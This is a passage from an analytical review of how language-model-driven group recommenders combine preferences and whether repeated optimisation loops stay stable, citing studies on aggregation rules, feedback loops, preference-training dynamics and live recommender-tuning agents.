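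A recommender that relies on a language model's arithmetic could therefore follow its rule in the first month and stray from it later, because the household has rated more films. This is easy to avoid by using ordinary code, which applies these rules exactly however many ratings there are. Waterschoot and colleagues used such code to mark the models' answers.

### When nobody names a rule

In a second experiment, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (*Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, 2025) gave four small models the ratings of 1,500 invented groups of four and asked for a top ten and an explanation. They measured how closely each top ten matched the lists that four rules would produce, with 1 being a perfect match.

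Llama, Mistral and Phi-4 generally came closest to the additive rule, and Gemma 3 to the most pleasure rule. With 25 items, for example, Llama scored 0.92 against the additive rule and 0.88 against most pleasure, while Gemma scored 0.91 and 0.95. These gaps are weak evidence about which rule a model follows. All the rules favour highly rated items, so a list that resembles one will usually resemble the others.

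The models' explanations don't establish which rule they used. Gemma's explanations mentioned averaging in about four fifths of cases, but its lists matched the "most pleasure" rule at least as well as they matched averaging. Averaging ranks items in the same order as adding when everyone has rated everything. Llama's explanations mentioned averaging in 21 per cent of cases with 25 items and 74 per cent with 75, yet its lists matched the additive rule less well with 75 items, even after allowing for the lower scores that random lists get there. The share of Mistral's explanations that described the list as diverse rose from 11 to 64 per cent, but the items were identified only by number and had no descriptions, so it is unclear what diversity could mean here.

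The researchers sorted the explanations by keyword, which shows what they mentioned but not what the model computed. Still, anyone who checks a recommender by reading its explanations could easily miss a change in the rule it uses to combine preferences, or see a change that didn't happen. If the same pattern holds over many rounds, just adding options to the menu could change that rule.

Du's audit tests newer models on cases where the choice of rule matters. In one of them, two people rate five options as follows.

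| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The additive rule picks C, with 10 points, and least misery picks D. When the user let them choose any reasonable method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen picked C and Claude picked D.

The audit used 600 such conflicts with random ratings and 600 with real ratings from MovieLens. The table gives the share of recommendations that matched the additive rule. Nearly all the others matched the least-misery rule.

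| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody says who chooses the rule, random ratings | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Nobody says who chooses the rule, MovieLens ratings | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| User lets the model choose, random ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| User lets the model choose, MovieLens ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

Even a small change in the request can shift a model towards a different rule, and the direction of the shift depends on the model. Du warns against reading these shares as "stable aggregation policies".

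The models' choices also varied when the prompt did not. When Du sent an identical prompt twice, the choice changed in 8.0 per cent of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.4 per cent for Claude and 10.0 per cent for Qwen. If a household had ratings like these that never changed, and the recommender queried the model afresh each evening, the film would change an average of 0.7, 1.8 and 0.9 times respectively over ten evenings. These figures are extrapolated from pairs of answers and apply only where the two rules conflict. A model that could see its earlier answers might repeat them, or might alternate between films for fairness.

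Changes of this kind are noise, not a cycle, but they would look like instability to the household. They can also have lasting effects if an accidental choice changes what people want next.

When users in the audit said they wanted to decide how to trade off their preferences, the models chose for them in only one of 3,600 cases, and almost always set out the alternatives and asked. When nobody mentioned this, the models recommended something at least 93 per cent of the time. As a remedy, a designer could have the model ask the group once for a rule, record the answer, and apply it from then on.

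*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tests models over many steps, which is rare, but on a different task. A model repeatedly assigns work to a community of smaller models and can favour total output or equal shares. Limiting the length of its answers pushed it further towards total output, while threats or temptations in the prompt could push it towards equality. Members of a long-running group recommender who lobby the model might similarly change its rule for combining preferences, but the test did not involve recommendations or human recipients.

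### Letting a model pick the rule for each group

In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (July 2026), Waterschoot and colleagues have the model choose a rule deliberately. Ordinary code works out what each of six rules would recommend. A small model, which they trained on people's judgements of group recommendations, then scores each recommendation five times for fairness, satisfaction and likely agreement. The group gets the recommendation with the highest average score.

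The test used 16 invented groups of five people choosing among ten restaurants. The model picked the additive rule six times, taking turns four times, least misery and most pleasure twice each, and approval and majority once each. It used most pleasure only for groups whose members had similar tastes.

The researchers then asked 284 people to judge the recommendations on a scale from −3 to 3. The model's picks had the highest average for fairness, at 0.82, against 0.61 for taking turns, the best single rule. They also came first for agreement, at 0.81 against 0.76 for the additive rule. For satisfaction, they came just behind taking turns, at 0.68 against 0.70. The overall differences in fairness were not statistically significant. The clearest gains were in groups split into two camps, where the model's picks seemed fairer than those of the additive rule or approval. The participants judged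 other people's groups, so the study doesn't show whether members would be happier with the model's picks.

This arrangement removes the arithmetic errors, but the rule can now change whenever the ratings do. The study covers one round, so it can't show the effects of such changes. In a small example of what could happen, John, Adam and Mary choose only between items A and G. John and Mary always rate A at 10. Adam rates A at 1 on the evening after watching it and at 4 on the evening after watching G. John and Adam always rate G at 6, and Mary always rates it at 5.

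The additive rule would pick A every evening, and least misery would pick G every evening, so the household would settle under either. Suppose instead that a selector uses the additive rule unless somebody rates its choice at 2 or lower, in which case it uses least misery. After an evening with G, Adam rates A at 4, so the selector picks A. After an evening with A, he rates it at 1, so the selector switches to G. The household alternates between A and G forever, even though the selector is sensible and never changes.

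A second risk is that the scores vary. If two rules are nearly tied, five new scores could reverse their order and change the recommendation even though the ratings stayed the same.

### Ratings that depend on the question

So far the models have received everyone's ratings as numbers. If the members describe their tastes in words, a model may also have to estimate the numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such estimates are consistent with each other. If a model estimates that someone would pay up to $200 for one hotel room and $150 for another, it should also estimate that the person would prefer the first until it cost $50 more than the second.

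In tests of six models on flights, flats and hotels, the answers were often inconsistent with each other, especially between the two kinds of question. Averaging many answers doesn't help, because the averages are also inconsistent. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single score per item can reproduce a model's judgements faithfully.

This weakens the argument that totals cannot form a cycle, because that argument assumes each item has one score. The argument still holds for a recommender that asks for one score per item and keeps it, but might not hold for one that scores new films individually and compares old ones in pairs. This too is an inference, since the study involved no groups or repeated recommendations, and inconsistent amounts don't always produce a cycle.

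### Errors that come back as data

In *Echoes in the Loop*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) follow a model's errors through repeated rounds. They identify five roles for language models in recommenders: adding invented interactions to the training data, writing profiles of users and items, choosing the recommendations, explaining them, and running the whole process as an agent. They test the first three, using an existing system for each.

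The data come from MovieLens, Amazon's book section and the review site Yelp. Each system trains on the earlier part of the data and then runs for five periods. People are active as often as they were in the data, but the simulation records them as having consumed whatever the system recommended. The system retrains on those records before the next period.

The profile writer, which used GPT-4o, was wrong about the occupation of 93 per cent of MovieLens users, the age of 74 per cent and the gender of 25 per cent. The occupation figure is high partly because the model called many people film critics, a category MovieLens doesn't have. When the researchers ran the profile writer twice on the same users, it gave a different age in 21 per cent of cases. The system that chose recommendations directly named items that don't exist, from 4 per cent of the time on MovieLens to 13 per cent on Yelp.

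These errors mostly persisted instead of growing. The error rate for occupation, for example, stayed above 93 per cent throughout. But the two systems that used a model to prepare training data recommended more popular items than people had chosen, and this popularity bias grew between the first period and the fifth.

The system that chose recommendations directly also divided its users into two groups. The distance between the groups in its internal representation rose from 3.73 to 9.29, although both liked much the same genres. A conventional recommender showed little or no such separation.

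Park and colleagues suspect that the system was relying on its own output. For 86 to 92 per cent of users, the past item it paid most attention to was one it had recommended itself. When half of each period's new records were real choices, this fell to between 45 and 65 per cent. But the system may simply attend mainly to recent items, which would produce similar figures because the recommended items are the latest in each person's history. Either way, the system got better over the five periods at finding items people had really chosen when the new records included real choices, and got worse when they didn't.

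Users in this simulation can't refuse a recommendation and their tastes don't change, so it shows how a system's records can drift away from its users' actual tastes. Park and colleagues describe the version without real choices as a stress test, not a realistic deployment. The systems also serve individuals rather than groups, but a group recommender that took its members' profiles from such a system would be combining partly invented preferences, however well it applied its rule for combining them.

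### Generative recommenders with simulated users

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lets users respond to recommendations, but its users are also language models. Its simulation, RecLoop, compares two older recommenders, which score every item, with two generative ones, which write out an item as a short series of codes, from broad to specific. About 5,000 simulated users shop for office products and 19,000 for toys. In each of 15 rounds, each user sees five items and picks one, and the recommender retrains. Every five rounds, the model playing the user revises its description of the user's tastes.

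The table shows how much users' final lists overlapped with each other and how concentrated recommendations were on a few items, as measured by the Gini coefficient.

| | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Concentration, toys, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (older) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.60 to 0.91 |
| Mamba4Rec (older) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.57 to 0.76 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
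| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.90 to 0.92 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally narrow people's choices less than older systems do and make users less alike. This holds for office products, but for toys, OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four systems, and both generative systems were more concentrated than the older ones throughout. The range of product categories that each user saw usually shrank more slowly with the generative systems, but TIGER also narrowed in the codes it used internally. On office products, the share of its recommendations that began with one of the ten most common codes rose from 27 to 87 per cent.

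OneRec is the most relevant case for cycles because its variety fell and recovered several times instead of declining steadily. For toys, the overlap between its users' lists rose from 0.048 to 0.103 by the fourth round and then fell back. The researchers ran each combination only once, so these swings could be chance variation in retraining. The variety of categories also doesn't show whether the same categories kept returning.

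The use of simulated users also limits the results. Yang and colleagues did not check them against real shoppers' behaviour, and the users had to pick one of five items, so they couldn't reject them all. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators were too cooperative, too alike and too positive, and showed little realistic frustration. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026), a trait included in simulated users' instructions only to control how long they browsed also changed what they liked.

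Using several models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and 58 per cent of the variation in their errors was common to all six. Much of this shared error was the same in every country, so comparing two countries cancelled that part out. Even then, 64 per cent of the comparisons clear enough to judge were wrong by more than ten percentage points.

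By analogy, RecLoop's comparisons between recommenders may be more reliable than its absolute figures, and Yang and colleagues also suggest reading the results this way. But an error common to every simulated user cancels out only if it affects all the recommenders equally. If the simulated users never tire of anything, for example, comparing the recommenders won't reveal the cycles that boredom would cause.

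## Can repeated optimisation by a language model keep to a stable policy?

Repeated optimisation by a language model can keep to a stable policy if people's preferences stay fixed and each update is small enough. Nobody has shown that it can do so when the updates also change what people want.

Repeated optimisation by a language model can use a training loop or an editing loop. In a training loop, people compare the model's suggestions, and training adjusts the model's weights to fit their answers. In an editing loop, the weights stay fixed, and the model rewrites a prompt, a program or a recommender's settings after receiving the results. The mathematics of training loops is clearer, but the evidence from live platforms comes from editing loops.

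### How a training loop updates the policy

A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible responses. If the responses are films A, B and C, for example, the policy might be to recommend each a third of the time. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when a model's own suggestions supply the comparisons for its next round of training. They study Identity Preference Optimisation, a method that makes a response more likely the more often it wins comparisons, while keeping the new policy close to that of a reference model.

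Each round has four steps:

1. Set the reference model. It is a blend of the current model and a fixed original model, and α is the current model's share.
2. Sample responses for people to compare. A share λ of them comes from the current model, which is on-policy sampling, and the rest comes from a fixed outside source.
3. Work out each response's win rate, w, which is the probability that people prefer it to a response sampled in step 2.
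4. Multiply each response's probability under the reference model by e^(βw), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

If p is a response's current probability and r is its probability under the original model, its new probability is proportional to

p^α · r^(1−α) · e^(βw)

Here β is the strength of the update and is unrelated to the β in Hardt's model of retraining. Every round starts from the original model when α = 0 and from the latest one when α = 1. The analysis assumes that the win rates are known exactly, as if people had answered an unlimited number of comparisons.

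### When preferences form a circle

Suppose the group has a Condorcet cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + *a*. Chen and colleagues call *a* the cycle margin. If a random member of the three-person group from earlier answered each comparison, *a* would be 1/6, because two of the three members prefer the winner in each pair.

Recommending each film a third of the time is a fixed point if the original model and the outside source are balanced too. To see whether it is stable, suppose that A becomes slightly more likely. The reference model carries a share α of this deviation into the next round. The comparisons don't push the policy back towards balance or further towards A. They favour C, which beats A, at the expense of B. If we draw the deviation as an arrow, this push is at right angles to it and aβλ/√3 times as long. By Pythagoras, each round multiplies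 the deviation by the square root of α² + a²β²λ²/3. The balanced policy is therefore unstable if

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

Chen and colleagues prove that a policy that starts near the balanced one then keeps oscillating and never converges. They also give a condition under which the policy converges from any starting point, for any fixed preferences:

α + (βλ/2) · ‖P − ½‖₂ < 1

P is the table of probabilities that each response beats each other one. ‖P − ½‖₂ measures how far P is from a table in which every probability is ½, and for this cycle it equals a√3.

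With α = 0.5 and a = 0.3, the second condition becomes 0.5 + 0.26βλ < 1, so convergence is guaranteed when βλ is below about 1.9. The first condition becomes 0.25 + 0.03(βλ)² > 1, so the balanced policy is unstable when βλ is above 5. Between these limits, a policy that starts close to balance returns to it, but neither condition covers policies that start further away. For the three-person group, the two limits are about 3.5 and 9.

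The table follows the policy when βλ is 8, with full on-policy sampling.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 24% | 40% |
| 2 | 23% | 30% | 46% |
| 3 | 18% | 51% | 31% |
| 4 | 36% | 51% | 13% |
| 5 | 69% | 19% | 11% |
| 6 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 7 | 10% | 11% | 80% |
| 8 | 2% | 65% | 32% |
| 9 | 15% | 79% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 23% | 2% |

The model's most probable option changes from A to C to B and back to A, as the group's choice did under majority voting, and the swings in probability grow. With βλ = 3 and the same starting point, all three probabilities are within one percentage point of a third after six rounds.

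If α is 1, the balanced policy is unstable whenever the update strength, cycle margin and on-policy share are all positive. Smaller updates slow the spiral but do not stop it. A developer who always uses the latest model as the reference may therefore see a series of small changes that look harmless but never settle.

### When preferences agree on a ranking

Consistent preferences remove the oscillation but can let the policy collapse onto the top-ranked response. This can happen under a slightly stricter version of what Chen and colleagues call strong transitivity. Preferences are strongly transitive if the responses can be ranked so that, whenever A ranks above B and B ranks above C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

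Suppose 70 per cent of a group prefer film A to film B, the original model recommends each half the time, and β is 5. A's win rate is then 0.2 higher than B's whichever films the model samples, so each update multiplies the odds that it recommends A by e.

| α | Probability of A after 1 round | After 3 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 85% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 94% | 99.995% |
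| 1 | 73% | 95% | 100% |

The same preferences count again in every round, and α determines how much of the earlier rounds' effect remains. At α = 0.9, the three members in ten who prefer B almost never get it. The policy is stable by then, so this collapse is drift that ends in a fixed point rather than instability. Majority rule would also have chosen A every time. The collapse matters most if the designer wanted variety or if tastes might later change in B's favour, because a model that never suggests B collects no new comparisons about it.

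Chen and colleagues say that a more diverse reference model can't fundamentally prevent this, because its influence fades over the rounds. That is right at α = 1 but too strong for other values of α, because the original model is used again in every update. If the original model had given A a probability of only 10 per cent, the policy's probability of A at α = 0.5 would settle at 45 per cent instead of 88 per cent.

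The on-policy share λ makes no difference with two films. With more than two, Chen and colleagues show that sampling higher-ranked responses more often can widen the gaps between the top responses, so the sampling can reinforce the model's existing preferences.

A model can collapse onto one response even when people have no preference among the responses. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) examines a related kind of training, in which a model earns a reward for each correct answer. In a small test with three equally correct answers, the model came to give only one of them. The answer it happened to sample more often got more reinforcement, so the model sampled it even more. Early luck had a similar effect in Music Lab.

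### What the experiments tested

Chen and colleagues tested their conditions on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored 35,331 model responses on several qualities. For each prompt, they took four responses, compared each pair on one randomly chosen quality, and turned the difference in scores into a probability that one response would beat the other. This produced 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They ran the update for 3,000 rounds on each set.

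In the cyclic cases, the probabilities varied more over time, on average, when α or βλ was higher. The amount of variation differed a lot between cases, as the theory predicts, because some cycles are weaker than others. In the strongly transitive cases, raising either α or βλ made the final policy more concentrated, often on a single response.

These are simulated updates to four probabilities, and no language model was retrained. The cyclic cases make up only 2 per cent of the total, but that figure is weak evidence of how often people's preferences form cycles. Judging one pair on one quality and the next pair on another can create a cycle even if nobody holds cyclic preferences.

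The most important point for group recommenders is that the preferences stayed fixed throughout, so all the oscillation came from the model's repeated optimisation. If the group's tastes respond to the model, a loop that passes both tests can still oscillate.

With two films, α = 0.5 and a balanced original model, there can be no Condorcet cycle, and the loop settles under any fixed preferences. But suppose members tire of what they keep getting, so that the share who prefer A always equals the latest model's probability of recommending B. Near the balanced policy, each round then multiplies the deviation from it by α − β/4, so the loop settles if β is below 6. At β = 8, it ends up alternating between recommending A 89 per cent of the time and 11 per cent of the time.

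A developer who checked the convergence condition at the balanced policy would find nothing wrong. The group is evenly split there, so ‖P − ½‖₂ is zero and the condition holds for any β. The condition describes the preferences at one moment, but the oscillation comes from how they change. (This example extends the published model and is not a result from it.)

### Training methods built for circular preferences

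Because a Condorcet cycle leaves no single best film, several recent training methods aim for a mixture of films. They treat training as a game in which policies win or lose comparisons against each other. The goal is an equilibrium, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. For the cycle of A, B and C, the equilibrium is the balanced policy.

Finding that equilibrium is harder than defining it. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) split preferences into a part that fits a ranking and a part that is cyclic (A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A). Their training emphasises the ranking part at first and gradually brings in the cyclic part. They prove that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium.

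The average can behave very differently from the latest policy. In the table that starts at 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the average over the last five rounds is fairly balanced, at 29 per cent for A, 37 for B and 34 for C. The latest policy, however, recommends A three times in four. A designer could use the average by picking at random among the old models, as in Farina and Perdomo's mixtures, but would get no benefit from the theorem by deploying only the newest model.

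Huang and colleagues' theorem is unusual in allowing the preference scores to change during training, but the scores must approach a fixed target quickly enough, on a schedule that the designer controls. The preferences of members who get bored of each new favourite would not meet this condition. The reported tests cover three rounds of training, in which the gradual schedule raised the model's win rate on a standard benchmark from 43.0 to 44.75 per cent. This suggests that the model's answers improved, but it does not show that the policy would stay stable in the long run.

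*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result. The newest policy itself converges under "optimistic" updates, which treat the latest results as a forecast of the next ones. The theorem again assumes fixed preferences, and it requires an equilibrium in which every response has a positive probability. The circle of three films has such an equilibrium, but adding a fourth film that loses to all the others breaks this condition, because the equilibrium never recommends that film.

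*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) handles several criteria at once, each of which may produce circular preferences. For each prompt, the method trains the model on the criterion by which it currently does worst. It also keeps the hypothetical opponent close to a fixed reference model, so training doesn't have to guard against every possible opponent. The criteria come from language models acting as judges. If each criterion were instead one household member's opinion, the method would resemble least misery.

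*S-SPPO* (2026) finds that a policy can also degenerate when the judge confidently prefers one of two responses that mean almost the same thing, and that making the judge less confident in these cases steadies training. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard methods may learn very slowly when the pull towards the reference model is weak, unless the designer adds deliberate exploration so that the model tries more varied responses.

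### When the model edits and the weights stay fixed

An editing loop can cycle even when it involves no training or people. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to paraphrase a text and then keep paraphrasing the result, for 15 rounds in all. The wording soon began to alternate between two similar versions rather than moving steadily further from the original.

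The researchers measured this with a score that reaches 1 if every text is identical to the one two rounds earlier. On English sentences, for example, the score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. These cycles are approximate, since few of the texts repeated exactly. The models all date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

The likely reason is that the task can undo itself. A paraphrase has to differ from the text in front of the model, and the previous version is a natural way to meet that requirement. Translation back and forth, polishing and changes of style gave similar results. (For translation, this is hardly surprising.)

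Wang and colleagues tried several ways of breaking the cycle:

- Picking one of four prompts at random, or switching between four models, left the two-step pattern in place.
- Raising the randomness of the output made the versions differ more, but they still alternated. Raising it further produced nonsense.
- Replacing 5 per cent of the words with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73. Swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.
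- Showing the model the previous version as well, and asking for something different from both, produced a three-step cycle.
- Generating several paraphrases and choosing one at random weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. By default, the experiment had kept the most probable of ten.

A recommender told to "suggest something different from last time" has much the same task. If two films stand out, it may alternate between them. If it must also avoid the film before last, it may rotate among three, so remembering more past films lengthens the cycle but doesn't remove it. A household that gets bored easily could want such a cycle.

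The paraphrasing loop's only goal is to make the text different. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, study loops in which a model receives a program or prompt, some evidence of how well it worked, and an instruction to improve it. Such loops are still uncommon in practice. The paper cites a survey in which only 9 per cent of systems built around language models used any automated optimisation, including prompt optimisation.

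Three choices by the designer strongly affected the results. One was whether the program started as a single function or as several. When the task was to predict house prices, the best program that started as a single function beat 76 per cent of entries in a public competition, compared with 55 per cent for the best that started as several. When the task was to predict which spaceship passengers disappear, the single-function start did worse, with 73 per cent against 87. Each figure is the best of only five runs, and the averages in the spaceship task were nearly equal, so luck may explain part of the gap.

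Another choice was how long a record of consequences the model received before each revision. For programs that play Atari games, longer records led to better play in four games, and feedback after every move worked better in the other four. For a group recommender, this choice determines whether the optimiser can detect boredom. Feedback from one evening can show that a household enjoyed film A, but not that it had tired of A by the end of the week.

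The last choice was how many examples to show at each revision. Showing three or five often helped early on, but progress could then stop. With single examples, progress was noisier but sometimes continued for longer. A steady score may therefore mean only that the optimiser is no longer finding better revisions.

*Enhance Large Language Models as Recommendation Systems with Collaborative Filtering* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a language model suggests films or books to one user, a separate program estimates how that user would rate them, and the model revises its list. A second and third revision hardly changed the lists' accuracy, but the lists themselves may have kept changing, since different lists can be equally accurate. The users' ratings were also fixed records, so users could not tire of what was recommended.

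### Language models that adjust live recommenders

Several companies now let language models adjust recommenders that real people use. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that does this every three days. In each cycle, the model is given data on how the parts of the recommender are performing and a memory of its last three cycles, including its decisions and their measured effects. It then proposes limited changes. Ordinary code adjusts the proposal if it would exceed a fixed budget, and the new settings stay live until the next cycle. A/B tests measure the effect by comparing users who get the new settings with users who don't.

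On one video service, CORAL decided how many candidate videos each of several sources could contribute. The paper reports three rounds:

- In the first, total watch time rose slightly, but the number of viewing sessions didn't change significantly.
- In the second, the model moved the budget around more aggressively and overcorrected. The effect was neutral.
- The third combines several further cycles. Sessions rose by 0.16 per cent and watch time by 0.15 per cent, at no extra serving cost.

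When the model could choose separate settings for different kinds of users, sessions among new users with little history rose by 0.23 per cent. On another service, CORAL set how much computing power to use for each group of users. This saved millions of dollars a year, and a second round increased the savings by 44 per cent without significantly changing engagement.

These are real gains, measured on millions of people. But three reported rounds can't show long-run stability, although Azhar and colleagues conclude that the loop converges on a better configuration over successive rounds. A small gain, an overcorrection and a larger gain could be the start of a loop that settles or of one that overshoots every few weeks. The separate cycles inside the third round would help to distinguish the two, but the paper doesn't report them.

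Azhar and colleagues assume that the best settings keep moving as content and behaviour change, and they want the system to follow, so settling isn't quite the aim. The settings should then never stop changing, and someone who sees only the settings can't tell successful tracking from a cycle. Retesting old settings would help. If a setting that the system abandoned a month ago now outperforms the current one, and the current one does better again a month later, either the audience or the system is cycling.

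With only three three-day cycles in memory, the model has no record of what it tried twelve days ago. It could therefore move through four settings, each of which looks better than the last, and return to the first without detecting the loop. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but the team used default values for the cycle length and memory and had not tuned them.

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube runs two agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. One proposes changes and tests them offline throughout the day. The other decides once a day which changes to try on real users and which trials to stop. Both read a journal of all earlier experiments, including failures, and follow limits on how much certain measures may worsen. The paper reports several successful launches.

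These agents can also rewrite the reward, the formula that sets which outcomes the recommender pursues. If the reward changes at each step, optimisation can go in circles even if nobody's tastes change, because each step can be an improvement by the reward in use at the time. YouTube makes the final decision using measures of long-term user satisfaction that the agents don't control. That should prevent this kind of circle, although a fixed measure can still reward changing people instead of serving them.

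Other teams are building similar systems. *AgentX* (2026) describes one in production that proposes, programs and runs its own experiments, then learns from the results. *RecHarness* (2026) warns that models that freely choose what to try spread their trials too widely, given that each trial takes substantial resources and gives a noisy result.

No study appears to combine a real group, preferences that respond to the recommendations, and a language model that keeps optimising. CORAL comes closest, because millions of people share the settings it chooses. But each person sees personalised recommendations, and the tests measure how much people watch, not whether their tastes change or whether CORAL causes the change.

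### Which safeguards have support?

Mathematical results support using fixed anchors, smaller updates and outside data in training loops, but these methods don't all work against the same kind of instability. The table compares the two examples above, in which α starts at 0.5.

| Safeguard | Circle of three films, fixed preferences (a = 0.3) | Two films, members tire of the favourite |
|---|---|---|
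| Anchor fully to the original model (α = 0) | Helps: the limit for βλ rises from 5 to 5.8 | Hurts: the limit for β falls from 6 to 4 |
| Make smaller updates (lower β) | Helps | Helps |
| Compare more responses from outside (lower λ) | Helps | Makes no difference |

The anchor has opposite effects in the two cases because it replaces carry-over from the last policy. In the circle, this carry-over adds to the rotation, but when members are bored, it slows the swing from one film to the other. Chen and colleagues recommend anchoring more strongly to a fixed model. This is sound advice for the fixed preferences they study, and it also limits collapse, but it could make the policy less stable for a group whose tastes react quickly.

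Smaller updates are the safest choice because they help in both examples, but they make the model slower to follow real changes in taste. CORAL also limits the size of each change, though the paper doesn't test what happens without that limit.

In the model of Chen and colleagues, λ controls which responses people compare but doesn't change whose opinions count. If β is 8, taking half of the responses from outside lowers βλ from 8 to 4, which brings the circle back below its limit of 5. Real data also protect variety when a model trains on its own writing. *No Model Required* (2026) reviews studies in which models lost diversity over repeated rounds of such training, roughly in proportion to the share of machine-made text. Real choices also helped the recommender in the simulation by Park and colleagues. These results don't show that outside data would stop a group from getting bored.

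The evidence for memory is the weakest. A record of measured results may have helped CORAL recover from its second round, but there is no comparison without memory to confirm this. In the paraphrasing experiments, a record of earlier outputs only lengthened the cycle. The memory's contents therefore probably matter more than its length. The optimiser can use a list of recent films to avoid repeating them, but a record of how each member rated them, and how those ratings recovered afterwards, could help it decide when to bring a film back.
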